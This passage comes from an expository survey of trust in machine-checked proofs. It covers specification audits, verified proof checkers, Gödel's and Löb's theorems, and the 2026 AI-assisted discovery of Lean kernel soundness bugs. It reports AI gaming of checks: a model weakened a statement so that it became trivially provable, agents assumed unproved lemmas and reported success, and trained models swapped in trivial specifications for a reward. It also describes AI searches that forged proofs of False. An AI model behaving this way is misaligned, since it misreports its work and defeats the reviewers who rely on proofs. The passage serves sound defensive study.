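Tools can detect some vacuous specifications automatically by checking that at least one run reaches each assertion. Priya and colleagues found the impossible condition on $a$ and $b$ this way. In practice, compilers delete code that can never run, including unreachable assertions, before the tool runs. The researchers made their tool report such deletions, but most had nothing to do with specifications, and the reports were too noisy to use. Reachability is also a low standard, because an assertion that is true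 of every program passes, as does a theorem whose assumptions only a few odd inputs meet. Priya and colleagues write that they do not know what bugs remain.

### Independent audits

Adams argues that an outside expert should audit any large formal proof without assuming that the people who wrote it were competent or acting in good faith. The auditor reruns the proof, exports a record of its basic steps and replays the record in a second, simpler proof assistant. The auditor then reads the axioms, the final statement and every definition it depends on, as the second proof assistant displays them.

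The display needs checking because, as Pollack warned, the formula on the screen may not match the one inside the machine. In HOL Light, for example, a variable can have almost any name. Adams names one "!y. y", which is also how HOL Light writes "for every y, y ...". He then proves the trivial theorem that some number equals this variable, but on the screen the theorem appears to claim that some number equals every number.

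The auditor doesn't have to read the proof scripts, and Adams shows why reading them would be unreliable. He plants a false theorem that HOL Light accepts in a page of Flyspeck's scripts, prints the page, and challenges readers to find the trick. Exporting the proof exposes the trick at once, because the doctored file no longer runs.

He tried the method on the main part of Flyspeck, using a small proof assistant called HOL Zero. The statement to be judged is that for every packing $V$ there is a number $c$ such that, for all $r \geq 1$,

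$$|V \cap B(0, r)| \;\leq\; \frac{\pi r^3}{\sqrt{18}} + c\,r^2.$$

Here $V$ is the set of centres of spheres of radius 1, $B(0,r)$ is a ball of radius $r$, and the left-hand side counts the centres inside it. A set is a packing if any two of its points are at least 2 apart, so that the spheres don't overlap. The ball has $r^3$ times the volume of one sphere, so dividing both sides by $r^3$ turns the count into a density. The density is at most $\pi/\sqrt{18} + c/r$, and as the ball grows this bound approaches $\pi/\sqrt{18}$, or about 74%, Kepler's figure.

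A mathematically trained reader can follow that in a few minutes, but it does not complete the audit. Adams did not examine the definitions of distance, ball and the counting function. He also left out the parts of Flyspeck that establish results the theorem assumes. He had worked on Flyspeck, so by his own account the audit wasn't independent.

### Specifications that drop out

Some specifications need no audit because a larger proof makes them irrelevant, as in Chlipala's example of a processor's instructions. The same is true of CompCert's internal languages. The compiler translates C into assembly through a series of these languages, and each step has a proof, but the combined theorem mentions only C and assembly. A mistake in the definition of an internal language may make a proof harder or impossible, but it can't make the combined theorem false.

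This reduces what people have to read, but they still have to read the definitions at both ends. Csmith found faults in CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor, which is at the bottom end, so there was no proof beneath it to expose them.

### When AI writes the statements

*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes using Claude Opus 4.6 to prove one stage of CertiCoq correct. CertiCoq is a compiler for the language of Rocq. Human experts had taken several months to write a similar proof of about 5,300 lines. With human guidance, Claude wrote about 7,800 lines in 96 hours, but it also changed one of the statements it was supposed to prove.

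The statement concerned programs that never finish. CertiCoq's definitions give each program some *fuel*, which it uses up as it runs, and a program that never finishes runs out however much it starts with. To show that compiling preserves this behaviour, the earlier proof established that if the original program runs out of fuel, the compiled program also runs out, with at least as much fuel. This fails for the new stage because compiled programs can take fewer steps. For example, applying one variable to another takes three steps before compilation and two after.

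Claude dropped the "at least as much" condition and supplied zero as the amount of fuel. A program with no fuel runs out immediately, so the new statement was trivially true and Rocq correctly accepted the proof. The change was noticed only when the top-level theorem required the original statement. Paraskevopoulou calls this the most concerning behaviour observed in the project. The final theorem covers only programs that finish, as stated in the paper.

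An end-to-end proof therefore caught a weakened statement in the middle, but could not have caught one at the top. To guard against that, a person can write the top-level theorem before the AI system starts, then check that neither the theorem nor its definitions changed in what the system finally proved. This catches silent changes, but not the person's own mistakes.

Philipp's agents found other ways round the checks. When one could not prove some statements about ML-KEM, it told the proof tool to assume them and reported success. A human reviewer noticed, and Philipp added an instruction forbidding this. The agents then marked sections of code as exempt from proof. Philipp could not ban that outright, because some code, such as networking code, has to be exempt.

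Training can encourage the same behaviour. In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) trained language models to write specifications for existing programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. At first they rewarded a specification if it was well formed and the verifier could prove that the program met it. The share that passed rose, but the specifications got worse because the models had learned to replace hard-to-prove clauses with trivial ones.

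The researchers then added a reward for being at least as strong as a reference specification. Let $P$ stand for what a specification requires of the inputs and $Q$ for what it promises about the results. The verifier checks that

$$P_{\text{ref}} \Rightarrow P_{\text{new}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad P_{\text{ref}} \Rightarrow (Q_{\text{new}} \Rightarrow Q_{\text{ref}}).$$

The new specification must accept every input that the reference accepts and guarantee at least as much about the result. This requirement stopped the decline, though slightly fewer specifications passed. Some of the results went beyond anything in the training data. In one example, the trained language model worked out a formula for the values in a program's output as well as how many there were.

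But another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had written the references, and no person checked them one by one. The references also describe what existing programs do, so if a program has a bug, an accurate reference will include the bug and the program will pass. Yan and colleagues recognise this problem and propose deriving one specification from the code and another from the request in ordinary language, then checking that the two are equivalent. *Re:Form* tackles only the derivation from code.

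Donaldson is enthusiastic about AI-written proofs. He argues that if the checker works, a language model's bad proofs only waste time, however many it proposes. But he notes that a checker cannot catch mistakes in the specification, and he thinks reviewing and testing specifications is "more important than ever in an age of AI-generated proofs".

In Philipp's study, supervising the FrodoKEM work took about six hours, while a junior developer needed about six weeks for a comparable program and proof. As proofs take less human time, reading the specifications becomes a larger share of the work, and people may be tempted to skimp on it. A single, largely unattended run produced several of Philipp's later programs. Human review missed the FrodoKEM and SSH faults, which tests later caught.

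## Can a proof checker be proved correct?

A proof checker is a program, so engineers can write a specification for it and try to prove that it meets the specification. Somebody then has to check that proof, so the regress continues, but the work can still find faults. Whether a checker deserves trust depends on three things, and each needs its own argument:

- Consistency: the axioms and rules of the logic never lead to a contradiction.
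- Implementation: the checker's source code accepts only proofs that follow those rules.
- Compilation: the machine code behaves as the source code prescribes.

A proof checker can implement its logic perfectly and still be unreliable, because the logic itself may be inconsistent. A bug can also make a checker for a consistent logic accept an invalid proof. Either flaw can let the checker accept a proof of any statement, because every statement follows from a contradiction. If $P$ is true, then "$P$ or $Q$" is true, and if $P$ is also false, then $Q$ must be true, whatever $Q$ is.

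Implementation and compilation are ordinary problems in program verification. Consistency is harder, because of a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

### Why a theory cannot prove its own consistency

Let $T$ be a theory, which is a set of axioms with the usual rules of logic. Suppose that a computer program can list the axioms and that $T$ includes Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers (somewhat less arithmetic would do). A proof is a finite string of symbols, so we can encode proofs as numbers and express facts about proofs as facts about numbers. Let $\Box\varphi$ be the arithmetical sentence that expresses "$T$ proves $\varphi$", and let $\bot$ be a contradiction such as $0 = 1$. Let $\mathrm{Con}(T)$ be the sentence $\neg\Box\bot$, which expresses that $T$ is consistent.

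Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that if such a theory $T$ is consistent, then $T$ does not prove $\mathrm{Con}(T)$. The theorem requires $\Box$ to satisfy three conditions for all sentences $\varphi$ and $\psi$, where $T \vdash \varphi$ means that $T$ proves $\varphi$:

- (a) if $T \vdash \varphi$, then $T \vdash \Box\varphi$;
- (b) $T \vdash \Box(\varphi \to \psi) \to (\Box\varphi \to \Box\psi)$;
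- (c) $T \vdash \Box\varphi \to \Box\Box\varphi$.

The natural definition of "provable" satisfies all three, though logicians have built artificial ones that don't. Gödel also showed how to construct a sentence $G$ such that $T \vdash G \leftrightarrow \neg\Box G$. That is, $G$ is true exactly when $T$ does not prove it. The argument runs as follows.

1. Suppose $T$ proves $G$. By (a), $T$ proves $\Box G$. But $T$ also proves $\neg\Box G$, which follows from $G$, so $T$ is inconsistent. A consistent $T$ therefore does not prove $G$.
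2. $T$ can reproduce step 1. By (c), $T \vdash \Box G \to \Box\Box G$. Applying (a) and (b) to $G \to \neg\Box G$ gives $T \vdash \Box G \to \Box\neg\Box G$. Together these give $T \vdash \Box G \to \Box\bot$.
3. Turning that round, $T \vdash \neg\Box\bot \to \neg\Box G$. Since $\neg\Box G$ is equivalent to $G$, this means $T \vdash \mathrm{Con}(T) \to G$.
4. If $T$ proved $\mathrm{Con}(T)$, it would also prove $G$, which step 1 rules out for a consistent $T$.

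Löb's theorem, from 1955, generalises this. For any theory that meets the same conditions, consistent or not, and any sentence $\varphi$,

$$\text{if } T \vdash \Box\varphi \to \varphi, \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi.$$

A theory can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" only for statements it can already prove. To derive this from Gödel's theorem, suppose $T \vdash \Box\varphi \to \varphi$ and add $\neg\varphi$ to the axioms of $T$. The enlarged theory proves $\neg\Box\varphi$, which means that $T$ does not prove $\varphi$. But if $T$ does not prove $\varphi$, adding $\neg\varphi$ to $T$ causes no contradiction. The enlarged theory has therefore proved its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Since adding $\neg\varphi$ to $T$ leads to a contradiction, $T$ proves $\varphi$.

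A stronger theory can prove $\mathrm{Con}(T)$. For example, ZFC, the set theory most mathematicians use as their foundation, proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent. But ZFC cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, and any stronger theory that proves ZFC consistent has the same limitation. A proof in a theory that contains $T$ is also little help to someone who doubts $T$, because if $T$ is inconsistent, the larger theory is too, and an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including $\mathrm{Con}(T)$. However, the proof can use a theory that doesn't contain $T$. Gerhard Gentzen's 1936 consistency proof for Peano arithmetic used a theory that is weaker in most respects but includes one form of induction that Peano arithmetic can't justify.

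### HOL Light, Milawa and Candle

John Harrison, the developer of HOL Light, used it to prove two theorems about the consistency of its own logic in *Towards Self-verification of HOL Light* (2006). One theorem states that the logic is consistent without its axiom that an infinite set exists, and he proved it in the full logic. The other states that the full logic is consistent, and he proved it in a version of HOL Light with an extra axiom that supplies a larger universe of sets. Neither proof conflicts with Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, because each uses a stronger logic than the one it proves consistent.

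Harrison also proved that a detailed model of HOL Light's kernel follows the rules of the logic. He called the model imperfect, and it left out the kernel's mechanisms for adding definitions. The proof did not cover the compiler that turns the real kernel into machine code.

Milawa, which Jared Davis built for a 2009 thesis, has eleven levels of proof checker. Level 1 accepts only the most primitive steps of logic, and each higher level accepts larger steps, which makes proofs shorter. Davis proved that every statement provable at a higher level also has a Level 1 proof. He first wrote these proofs for Level 11, then translated them downwards, so that Level 1 checked the proof about Level 2, Level 2 checked the proof about Level 3, and so on. Löb's theorem prevents Milawa from proving that all its theorems are true, but Davis needed only the weaker result that the higher levels prove nothing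 that Level 1 cannot.

This leaves Level 1, which Davis thought simple enough for people to judge by reading. Davis and Magnus Myreen later verified it too, in HOL4, a relative of HOL Light. They proved that Milawa's logic is sound, that the 2,000 lines of Lisp in its kernel follow that logic, and that a Lisp runtime they had verified earlier executes the kernel correctly. The combined theorem, published in 2015, states that Milawa running on this Lisp prints only true statements. The result depends on HOL4 being correct and on the x86 processor behaving as their model describes. Milawa's logic is much weaker than HOL4's, so they could prove it sound in HOL4 without an extra axiom.

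Candle (Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues, 2022) does the same for a much stronger logic. It is a version of HOL Light written for CakeML, a programming language whose compiler has a correctness proof in HOL4. Ringer and colleagues note that CakeML's developers obtained a verified machine-code version of the compiler by applying it to itself. The developers did this inside HOL4's logic, so no unverified compiler had to translate the verified one. An attack like Thompson's would have to corrupt HOL4 or the software that runs it.

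Candle's main theorem states that every result its machine code exports is valid in higher-order logic, the logic of HOL Light. The theorem assumes a large enough universe of sets, for the same reason that Harrison needed an extra axiom. It also relies on HOL4 and a model of the processor. In 2023 Abrahamsson and Myreen added a function for fast computation to Candle's kernel. A new kernel feature ordinarily adds code that users must trust, but this one did not because they extended the proof to cover it.

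### A checker for Rocq, verified in Rocq

Candle and Milawa have few users compared with Rocq and Lean, whose kernels are larger. In Rocq and Lean, a statement is a type and a proof of it is an expression of that type. Checking the proof means checking that the expression has that type, so people usually call the checker a *type checker*. *MetaRocq* (Tabareau, Winterhalter and colleagues, 2025) puts Rocq's type checker at 18,000 lines, written over more than 35 years, with about one critical bug a year.

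MetaRocq, formerly MetaCoq, is a project to describe Rocq's logic in Rocq and verify a new type checker against the description. *Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq* (Sozeau, Forster and colleagues, 2024) proves that the new checker accepts everything the rules allow and nothing else. This version leaves out the module system and two other features. Carneiro, who is verifying a checker for Lean, says that without those last two it cannot yet check Rocq's standard library.

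The proof assumes *strong normalisation*, an axiom stating that simplifying a well-typed expression always ends, whatever the order of the steps. The developers need it to show that the checker always finishes when it compares two expressions. Rocq's consistency follows easily from strong normalisation, so by Gödel's theorem Rocq cannot prove strong normalisation unless Rocq is inconsistent. The developers also assume some properties of Rocq's test for whether a recursive definition is acceptable. As of September 2025, they were working on a verified version of that test.

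Sozeau and colleagues describe the result as a move from a "trusted code base" to a "trusted theory base", and slides by Winterhalter, one of the developers, use the heading "Shifting trust". Readers now have to trust the two assumptions and about 1,000 lines of rules, by Tabareau and colleagues' count, which is much less than 18,000 lines of program. The axiom is not an entirely new assumption, since anyone who relied on Rocq's kernel already needed the logic to be consistent.

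The developers have verified two steps of compilation. One removes the parts of an expression that don't affect the computation, and the other translates into one of the OCaml compiler's intermediate languages. OCaml's own compiler and runtime, which are unverified, handle the rest. Gitpedia's *Metarocq*, a copy of the project's documentation, describes a command that runs the verified checker on an expression from within Rocq. The command works alongside the ordinary kernel and does not replace it.

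### A checker for Lean, written in Lean

Lean's kernel is written in C++. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) presents a second checker, written in Lean, and a proof that parts of it are correct. The new checker is fast enough to be practical. It took 59 minutes to check Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and its dependencies, compared with 45 minutes for the C++ kernel. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), which describes a large collaboration in algebra, reports that the project used the new checker as a second check on its results.

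Carneiro has proved that the checker's four main functions follow the rules of the logic, provided that the collection of earlier definitions and theorems stays fixed. He has not finished the proof for adding a new item to that collection, which the kernel has to do whenever it accepts a theorem. The proof also leaves out inductive types, which Lean uses to define things like whole numbers and lists.

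Unlike MetaRocq, Lean4Lean does not need strong normalisation, which is known to fail for Lean. Carneiro instead made the checker stop when it reaches a limit of 1,000 nested calls. This limit can make it reject a valid proof but never accept an invalid one.

*Don't trust, verify* (Broekhoff, 2025) recounts a theorem from Carneiro's 2019 thesis. By this theorem, Lean's logic is consistent if ZFC remains consistent after adding, for every whole number $n$, the axiom that there are $n$ inaccessible cardinals. An inaccessible cardinal is an infinite size too large to reach from smaller ones by the usual operations of set theory. No weaker assumption of this kind would be enough, because Lean can model ZFC with any given number of inaccessible cardinals.

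That theorem was proved for Lean 3, and the proof does not directly cover some features that Lean 4 added to the kernel. Carneiro has also found an error in the thesis that affects *unique typing*, the claim that any two types of one expression are equal. He now lists unique typing as a conjecture. The consistency proof can avoid it, but the verification of the checker needs it in some form. In January 2026 Carneiro wrote that the soundness proof had still not been formalised.

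Lean4Lean's proof is unfinished and does not cover Lean's C++ kernel, but people sometimes credit it with more. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026) lists, among its reasons for trusting the kernel, that Lean4Lean has "independently self-verified" it. The two checkers are also not very independent. Carneiro wrote Lean4Lean to do the same things in the same order as the C++ kernel, and the two share a data structure, so most faults in one are probably in the other. This similarity makes the proof more relevant to the C++ kernel, but it also makes agreement between the two checkers weaker evidence that they are correct.

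| Project | Consistency | Implementation | Compilation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOL Light (Harrison) | Proof in HOL Light with an extra axiom | Proof for a model of the kernel, without definitions | No proof |
| Milawa | Proof in HOL4 | Proof in HOL4 | Proof down to x86 machine code |
| Candle | Proof in HOL4, assuming a large universe of sets | Proof in HOL4 | Proof down to machine code |
| MetaRocq | Follows from strong normalisation, an axiom | Proof in Rocq for a new checker, without some features | Proof as far as an OCaml intermediate language |
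| Lean4Lean | Paper proof for Lean 3, relative to a set theory | Partial proof in Lean for a new checker | No proof |

### What a self-proof is worth

An inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency, so a proof of $\mathrm{Con}(T)$ in $T$ would give no reason to trust $T$. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, such a proof would show that $T$ is inconsistent.

Gödel's theorem does not prevent Rocq from proving that an implementation of its checker follows Rocq's rules, as long as the proof does not also establish that the rules are consistent. But a faulty checker might accept a false proof of its own correctness, so the proof's value depends on how likely that is. A checker that accepted everything would accept such a proof. However, most soundness bugs appear only on unusual inputs that a proof written in good faith is unlikely to contain, so someone trying to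 verify the faulty code would be unable to prove the faulty part correct.

This is how Carneiro found a soundness bug in Lean that no test had exposed. The kernel often has to check whether an expression contains variables, and to save time it reads the answer from a small block of data stored with the expression. Carneiro could not prove that the stored answer was always right, because one of the numbers in the block could overflow. Lean detected the overflow but only printed an error message and continued with a block of zeros, which the kernel interpreted as "no variables". Wrapping a variable in $2^{24}$ (about 16.8 million) layers of a function that changes nothing was enough to trigger this error. It was then possible to prove that two different levels in Lean's hierarchy of types are equal, which makes the logic inconsistent.

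Lean's developers changed the program so that it crashes when the overflow occurs. That protects users but does not repair Lean4Lean's proof, which still depends on an assumption about the stored data that Carneiro calls unsound. One can prove in Lean that a certain stored number always stays below $2^{20}$, but the assumption equates that number with a quantity that has no limit. The running program never reaches a case where the two differ. But anything can be proved from a false assumption, so for now readers also have to trust that Carneiro's proof doesn't misuse this one.

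MetaRocq found a fault of the opposite kind, in which Coq's official checker rejected something the rules allow. The developers fixed it in Coq 8.14. The bug could not have made the checker accept a false theorem, but it shows that the program had differed from the written rules without anyone noticing.

Using a second proof assistant avoids much of the circularity. *Self-Certification* describes this for F\*, a programming language designed for verification. Its developers wrote the core type checker in F\* and ran it on itself. They then exported a record of the reasoning to Coq, which checked it. If a bug made the F\* checker wrongly approve itself, the error would go unnoticed only if Coq also accepted the faulty reasoning. HOL4 provides the same protection for Milawa and Candle.

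### An assumption that everyone shares

Even with a perfect checker, a proof about a program depends on the consistency of the logic. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, explain what this means for proofs of safety. They define a program $P$ as safe if no input $x$ and no number of steps $s$ produce a violation:

$$\mathrm{Safe}(P) := \forall x\, \forall s\; \neg\mathrm{Viol}(P, x, s).$$

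Suppose $T$ proves $\mathrm{Safe}(P)$ but $P$ is not safe. Then some input causes a violation after finitely many steps. $T$ can reproduce that run as a finite calculation, so it also proves that $P$ is unsafe and is therefore inconsistent. So if $T$ is consistent, any program it proves safe is safe, at least in the mathematical model of the program. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, $T$ cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent.

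Other guarantees need more than consistency. A program could search for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic and stop when it finds one. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, Gödel's theorem implies that it stays consistent when the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" is added. But the enlarged theory proves that the search will stop, which is false. To rely on a proof that a program always finishes, people therefore have to trust that the theory proves such claims only when they are true.

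Kang and Kim write that a safety proof does not remove risk completely but "moves it to four other places". These are the checker, the consistency of the theory, the mathematical definitions (including the specification), and the match between the model and the deployed system. They still see a gain, because each new program raises a new question about its own safety, whereas the consistency of $T$ is a single question that all proofs in $T$ share and that people have studied for a century.

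ZFC's age is some evidence that it is consistent, since a single contradiction would refute it and mathematicians have had every reason to notice one. When logics have been inconsistent, people have found out fairly quickly. Bertrand Russell found the contradiction in Gottlob Frege's system in 1902, nine years after Frege published the first volume on it. Per Martin-Löf proposed a type theory with a type of all types in 1971, and by 1972 Jean-Yves Girard had shown it to be inconsistent. Martin-Löf's theory is an ancestor of the ones in Rocq and Lean, so new combinations of rules need checking. ZFC's record supports Lean only as far as somebody has connected Lean's current rules to set theory, and part of that work remains to be done for Lean 4.

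A contradiction in ZFC might not do much harm to verified software either. Proofs about programs mostly use arithmetic, lists and induction, and would probably still work in a weaker theory without the faulty axiom. So in the finer bound, the chance that the guarantee fails given an inconsistent logic is probably small. This doesn't hold if the prover deliberately searches for contradictions, since it could use one to prove any program safe.

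### Trusting a successor

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) describes the same obstacle for an AI system that acts only when it can prove that an action is safe. Suppose such an agent reasons in $T$ and is to build a successor that follows the same rule. It can't examine the successor's actions in advance, so it needs to prove in general that any action the successor proves safe is safe. When the successor also reasons in $T$, this is $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$ for every sentence $\varphi$ of the form "this action is safe". By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove this only if it can already prove that every such action is safe. It could approve a successor that reasons in a weaker theory, but then each generation would reason in a weaker theory than the last. *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) gets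 round this in HOL4 by assuming a very large infinite cardinal, which makes it possible to derive "if $\varphi$ is provable, then $\varphi$" for a version of the logic inside HOL4. Covering a chain of successors takes an infinite series of such cardinals. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016) replaces proof with probability. Its algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and learns to trust its own future estimates, but the guarantees hold only in the long run, and the algorithm is far too slow to use.

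## Do proof checkers hold up when AI systems search them for faults?

Correctness proofs don't yet cover the kernels that most people run, so anyone deciding whether to trust Rocq, Lean or Isabelle has to judge it mainly by how often people have found soundness bugs in it and how much harm those bugs did. Until recently, nearly all users were trying to prove true theorems. In 2026 people began using AI systems to look for bugs, and in one month that summer Lean's developers fixed more soundness bugs than Isabelle's creator has counted in Isabelle in twenty years.

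### Soundness bugs among honest users

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, counts three soundness bugs in it, from 2005, 2015 and 2025. Rocq has had about one critical bug a year. Agda, another proof assistant, has a label on its public issue tracker for proofs of "False", the usual name for a contradiction. At one count, 74 reports with that label were closed and nine were open. These figures are a poor guide to which program is safest, because they also depend on how many people use each one, how many read its code, and what its developers count as a soundness bug. People have also found soundness bugs in very simple checkers, such as those for Metamath, which do little more than substitute one string of symbols for another.

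The bugs seem to have done little harm. Schmalz (2012) asked on Isabelle's mailing list whether any theorem prover gave stronger guarantees than Isabelle, and whether the difference mattered in practice. Paulson replied that he had never seen a piece of work "spoilt by soundness bugs in a theorem prover", but had seen many spoilt by unrealistic models, incorrect axioms or proofs of irrelevant properties. Honest users can also go wrong without a kernel fault. Isabelle's editor continues with later steps while an earlier one is stuck, and a student once handed in work that was almost entirely wrong because he hadn't noticed this.

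The 2015 Isabelle bug involved overloaded definitions, which give one name different meanings for different types of object. In a mailing-list discussion of the bug, Tjark Weber raised what he considered a more fundamental problem. He wrote that proof assistants had evolved among users who typically act in good faith. An Isabelle file that someone sends you isn't itself a machine-checked proof, even if it contains proofs that Isabelle can check.

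AI systems may not meet that condition. If developers train a system by rewarding accepted proofs, a false proof that the checker accepts earns the same reward as a genuine one, so training favours whichever is easier to produce. Philipp's agents had already found cruder ways to get around a proof tool, such as telling it to assume what they could not prove. If they exploited a soundness bug instead, a reviewer would find no such instruction.

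### Searching for a contradiction

In March 2026 Stérin reported an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, used hints from experts to look for proofs of False in several proof checkers. False is a convenient target because it cannot be true. The model produced seven proofs of False in Rocq, one in Lean4Lean, and two in nanoda, an independent Lean checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. It produced none in Lean's official kernel.

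The checkers can't be ranked by these numbers, because the hints were unequal. A searcher who knows which part of a program an expert suspects will find more there than one who starts without a hint, so some of the difference between Rocq and Lean may come from the hints. A fair ranking would need the same help, time and model for every checker.

Finding no faults in Lean's official kernel was also weak evidence that it had none, because a search covers only the inputs it tries. A cleverer searcher can try promising inputs sooner, but Kang and Kim prove that, with any fixed budget, it will find no faults in infinitely many faulty programs.

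### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Nobody knows whether it is true. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. Lean's official kernel and nanoda both accepted the proof.

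The proof was wrong. Kiran Gopinathan, who had earlier found a fault in Lean's runtime by searching lean-zip, reduced the proof to a short proof of False and reported it on 28 July. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, later published an account of the case, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. De Moura's team had a fix ready an hour after the report, and Lean's release notes (2026) show that a corrected version came out the same day.

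The file passed the two checkers through unrelated faults. Lean's kernel skipped a check on one part of an unusual kind of data type. Lean's ordinary user interface does make that check, so a proof could exploit the gap only by passing the definition straight to the kernel. Nanoda also made the check, but elsewhere it failed to verify a name. The proof used an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted and put it in the part that Lean's kernel skipped.

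Someone else had already reported the fault in nanoda, Bailey's checker, and it was fixed about a week before Gopinathan's report, so the false proof passed only an older version of nanoda. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the earlier report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the repair to Lean, suggested that both faults were found at about the same time because models strong enough to find them had just become available.

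De Moura had correctly argued in March that an exploit would have to get past all the kernels at once, and the Collatz file got past two of them. In his postmortem, he defended independent checking because the false proof had needed two distinct bugs in two programs, but he added that users need current versions of both. A third checker would not necessarily have helped. Lean4Lean had the same fault as the official kernel, because Carneiro had ported its treatment of data types from that kernel. The shared fault also suggests that the bug was older than Stérin's experiment and that the search in March had missed it.

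On 20 August VulnCheck's *CVE-2026-72844* (2026) entered the kernel's fault in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities.

### Eight faults in a month

The Collatz fault was one of several. Lean's developers had already released a repair on 22 July for a fault that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model (Lean, 2026). After the Collatz case, they reviewed the kernel themselves, and Lean's notes for version 4.33.0 (2026) list twelve changes to it. Five repaired definite soundness faults, including Hulin's and the Collatz fault, and a sixth repaired a possible one. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more faults that he had found with the company's internal models. Lean's notes for version 4.33.1 (2026) list the repairs.

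| Repair released | Fault, in general terms | What else would have stopped a false proof |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | A missing check on one kind of definition | Running the suspect file separately from the kernel |
| 28 July | An unchecked part of a data type | An up-to-date nanoda |
| 10 August | Three further faults, one of them in the module system | For two, running the file separately; for the third, an external checker such as nanoda |
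| 21 August | Stored answers that made later answers depend on the order of the questions | Nanoda |
| 21 August | A malformed expression that the kernel should have rejected | Probably Lean4Lean, but not nanoda |
| 21 August | A counter in Lean's runtime that could overflow | Any checker that doesn't use that runtime |

Another problem came from GMP, a library Lean uses to calculate with very large numbers. Older versions of GMP contain bugs that can produce wrong results in rare cases, and Lean's portable Linux releases had been using one of those versions. Checkers that don't depend on GMP would catch the resulting errors.

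These faults would hardly ever affect an honest user. According to Lean's release notes for version 4.34.0, released on 14 September 2026, all three of Selsam's faults need a deliberately constructed input. They matter to someone who checks proofs from an untrusted source, but not to a team that only compiles its own code. Paulson's 2012 view, which was based only on honest work, therefore still fits such work.

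### Why deliberate search changes the sums

Suppose that two checkers each accept one invalid proof in a million, and that their faults are unrelated. If an honest author makes a mistake, the chance that it slips past both is

$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-12}.$$

Someone who wants a false proof accepted doesn't have to wait for this coincidence. They can try random attempts on the first checker until they find a fault, which takes about a million attempts, do the same with the second, and then write one proof that uses both faults. This takes about two million attempts instead of a million million, because the two searches are separate and their attempts add rather than multiply. A third checker would make an honest author's mistake another million times less likely to get through, but would add only about a million attempts to the search.

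Random attempts are also the slowest way to search for faults. The checkers' source code is public, so an AI system can read it to look for a missing check. It can also run the checkers privately any number of times before showing anyone the result.

Extra checkers still help, because a search may fail. Let $q$ be the probability that a searcher with a certain budget finds a usable fault in any one checker, and let $C$ be the probability of finding a single fault that all the checkers share. With $n$ checkers, and assuming pessimistically that separate faults can always go into one proof,

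$$P(\text{a false proof gets through}) = C + (1 - C)\,q^n.$$

This has the same form as Littlewood and Rushby's formula for a reactor's two protection systems, where $C$ stood for a common cause that defeats both. The values below are invented.

| Number of checkers | $q = 0.5$, no shared faults | $q = 0.5$, $C = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.080 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.051 |

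Ten checkers would be very hard to beat if they shared no faults, but with shared faults the risk never falls below 5%, however many checkers people run. Checkers do share faults. In August, nanoda accepted the false proof based on the malformed expression, although Bailey had written nanoda separately. Lean4Lean had inherited the Collatz fault.

In the earlier invented example, the doubt about the checker was 0.001, and a proof reduced the total doubt from 0.31 to 0.031. With two checkers facing a determined searcher, the doubt about the checkers rises to 0.29 and the total to about 0.32, so the proof no longer reduces the total. But the 0.31 total assumed an honest programmer whose code had a 0.30 chance of being wrong. Code from somebody willing to forge a proof deserves much more doubt. If that doubt starts at 0.9, a proof accepted by two imperfect checkers is still worth having. A harder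 case is an AI system that writes code of ordinary quality and forges the proof because forging is easier. The forgery doesn't make the code worse, but the people who receive the code may stop testing it.

### Checking a proof from a stranger

A Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean checks it. People write new search procedures this way, but a hostile program running in the same process as the kernel can interfere with it. Hulin's fault worked this way, though according to the release notes, such a program already had cruder ways to interfere.

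Lean's *Comparator* is a tool for this situation, developed for competitions in which AI systems submit proofs. The person who wants the proof writes a challenge file that contains the theorem and leaves out its proof. The other party supplies a solution file. Comparator then works as follows:

1. It compiles both files in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a program can change.
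2. It exports the results as plain records of definitions and proofs.
3. It compares every definition that the theorem's statement uses, to make sure that the solution proves the theorem in the challenge.
4. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
5. It replays the exported proof in a kernel that no program from the solution file has touched, and optionally in nanoda as well.

Step 3 guards against weakened statements. The isolation would have stopped Hulin's fault and two of the faults repaired on 10 August. It did not stop the Collatz fault, because the kernel itself was wrong and the export preserved the false proof.

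Comparator's documentation lists what its users still have to trust. The sandbox and the operating system and hardware beneath it must be secure, and the documentation includes a workaround for one known hole in the sandbox. The challenge file and everything it imports must be trustworthy. The suspect file must not have been compiled on the same machine beforehand, because it could have altered the challenge. The kernel must be correct, although if the second check is switched on, only one of the kernel and nanoda has to be.

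In late July, neither Lean's kernel nor the older version of nanoda was correct. Two faulty checkers are still useful together if no invalid proof can get past both, and some of the faults in Lean's kernel would have been harmless to anyone who also ran nanoda.

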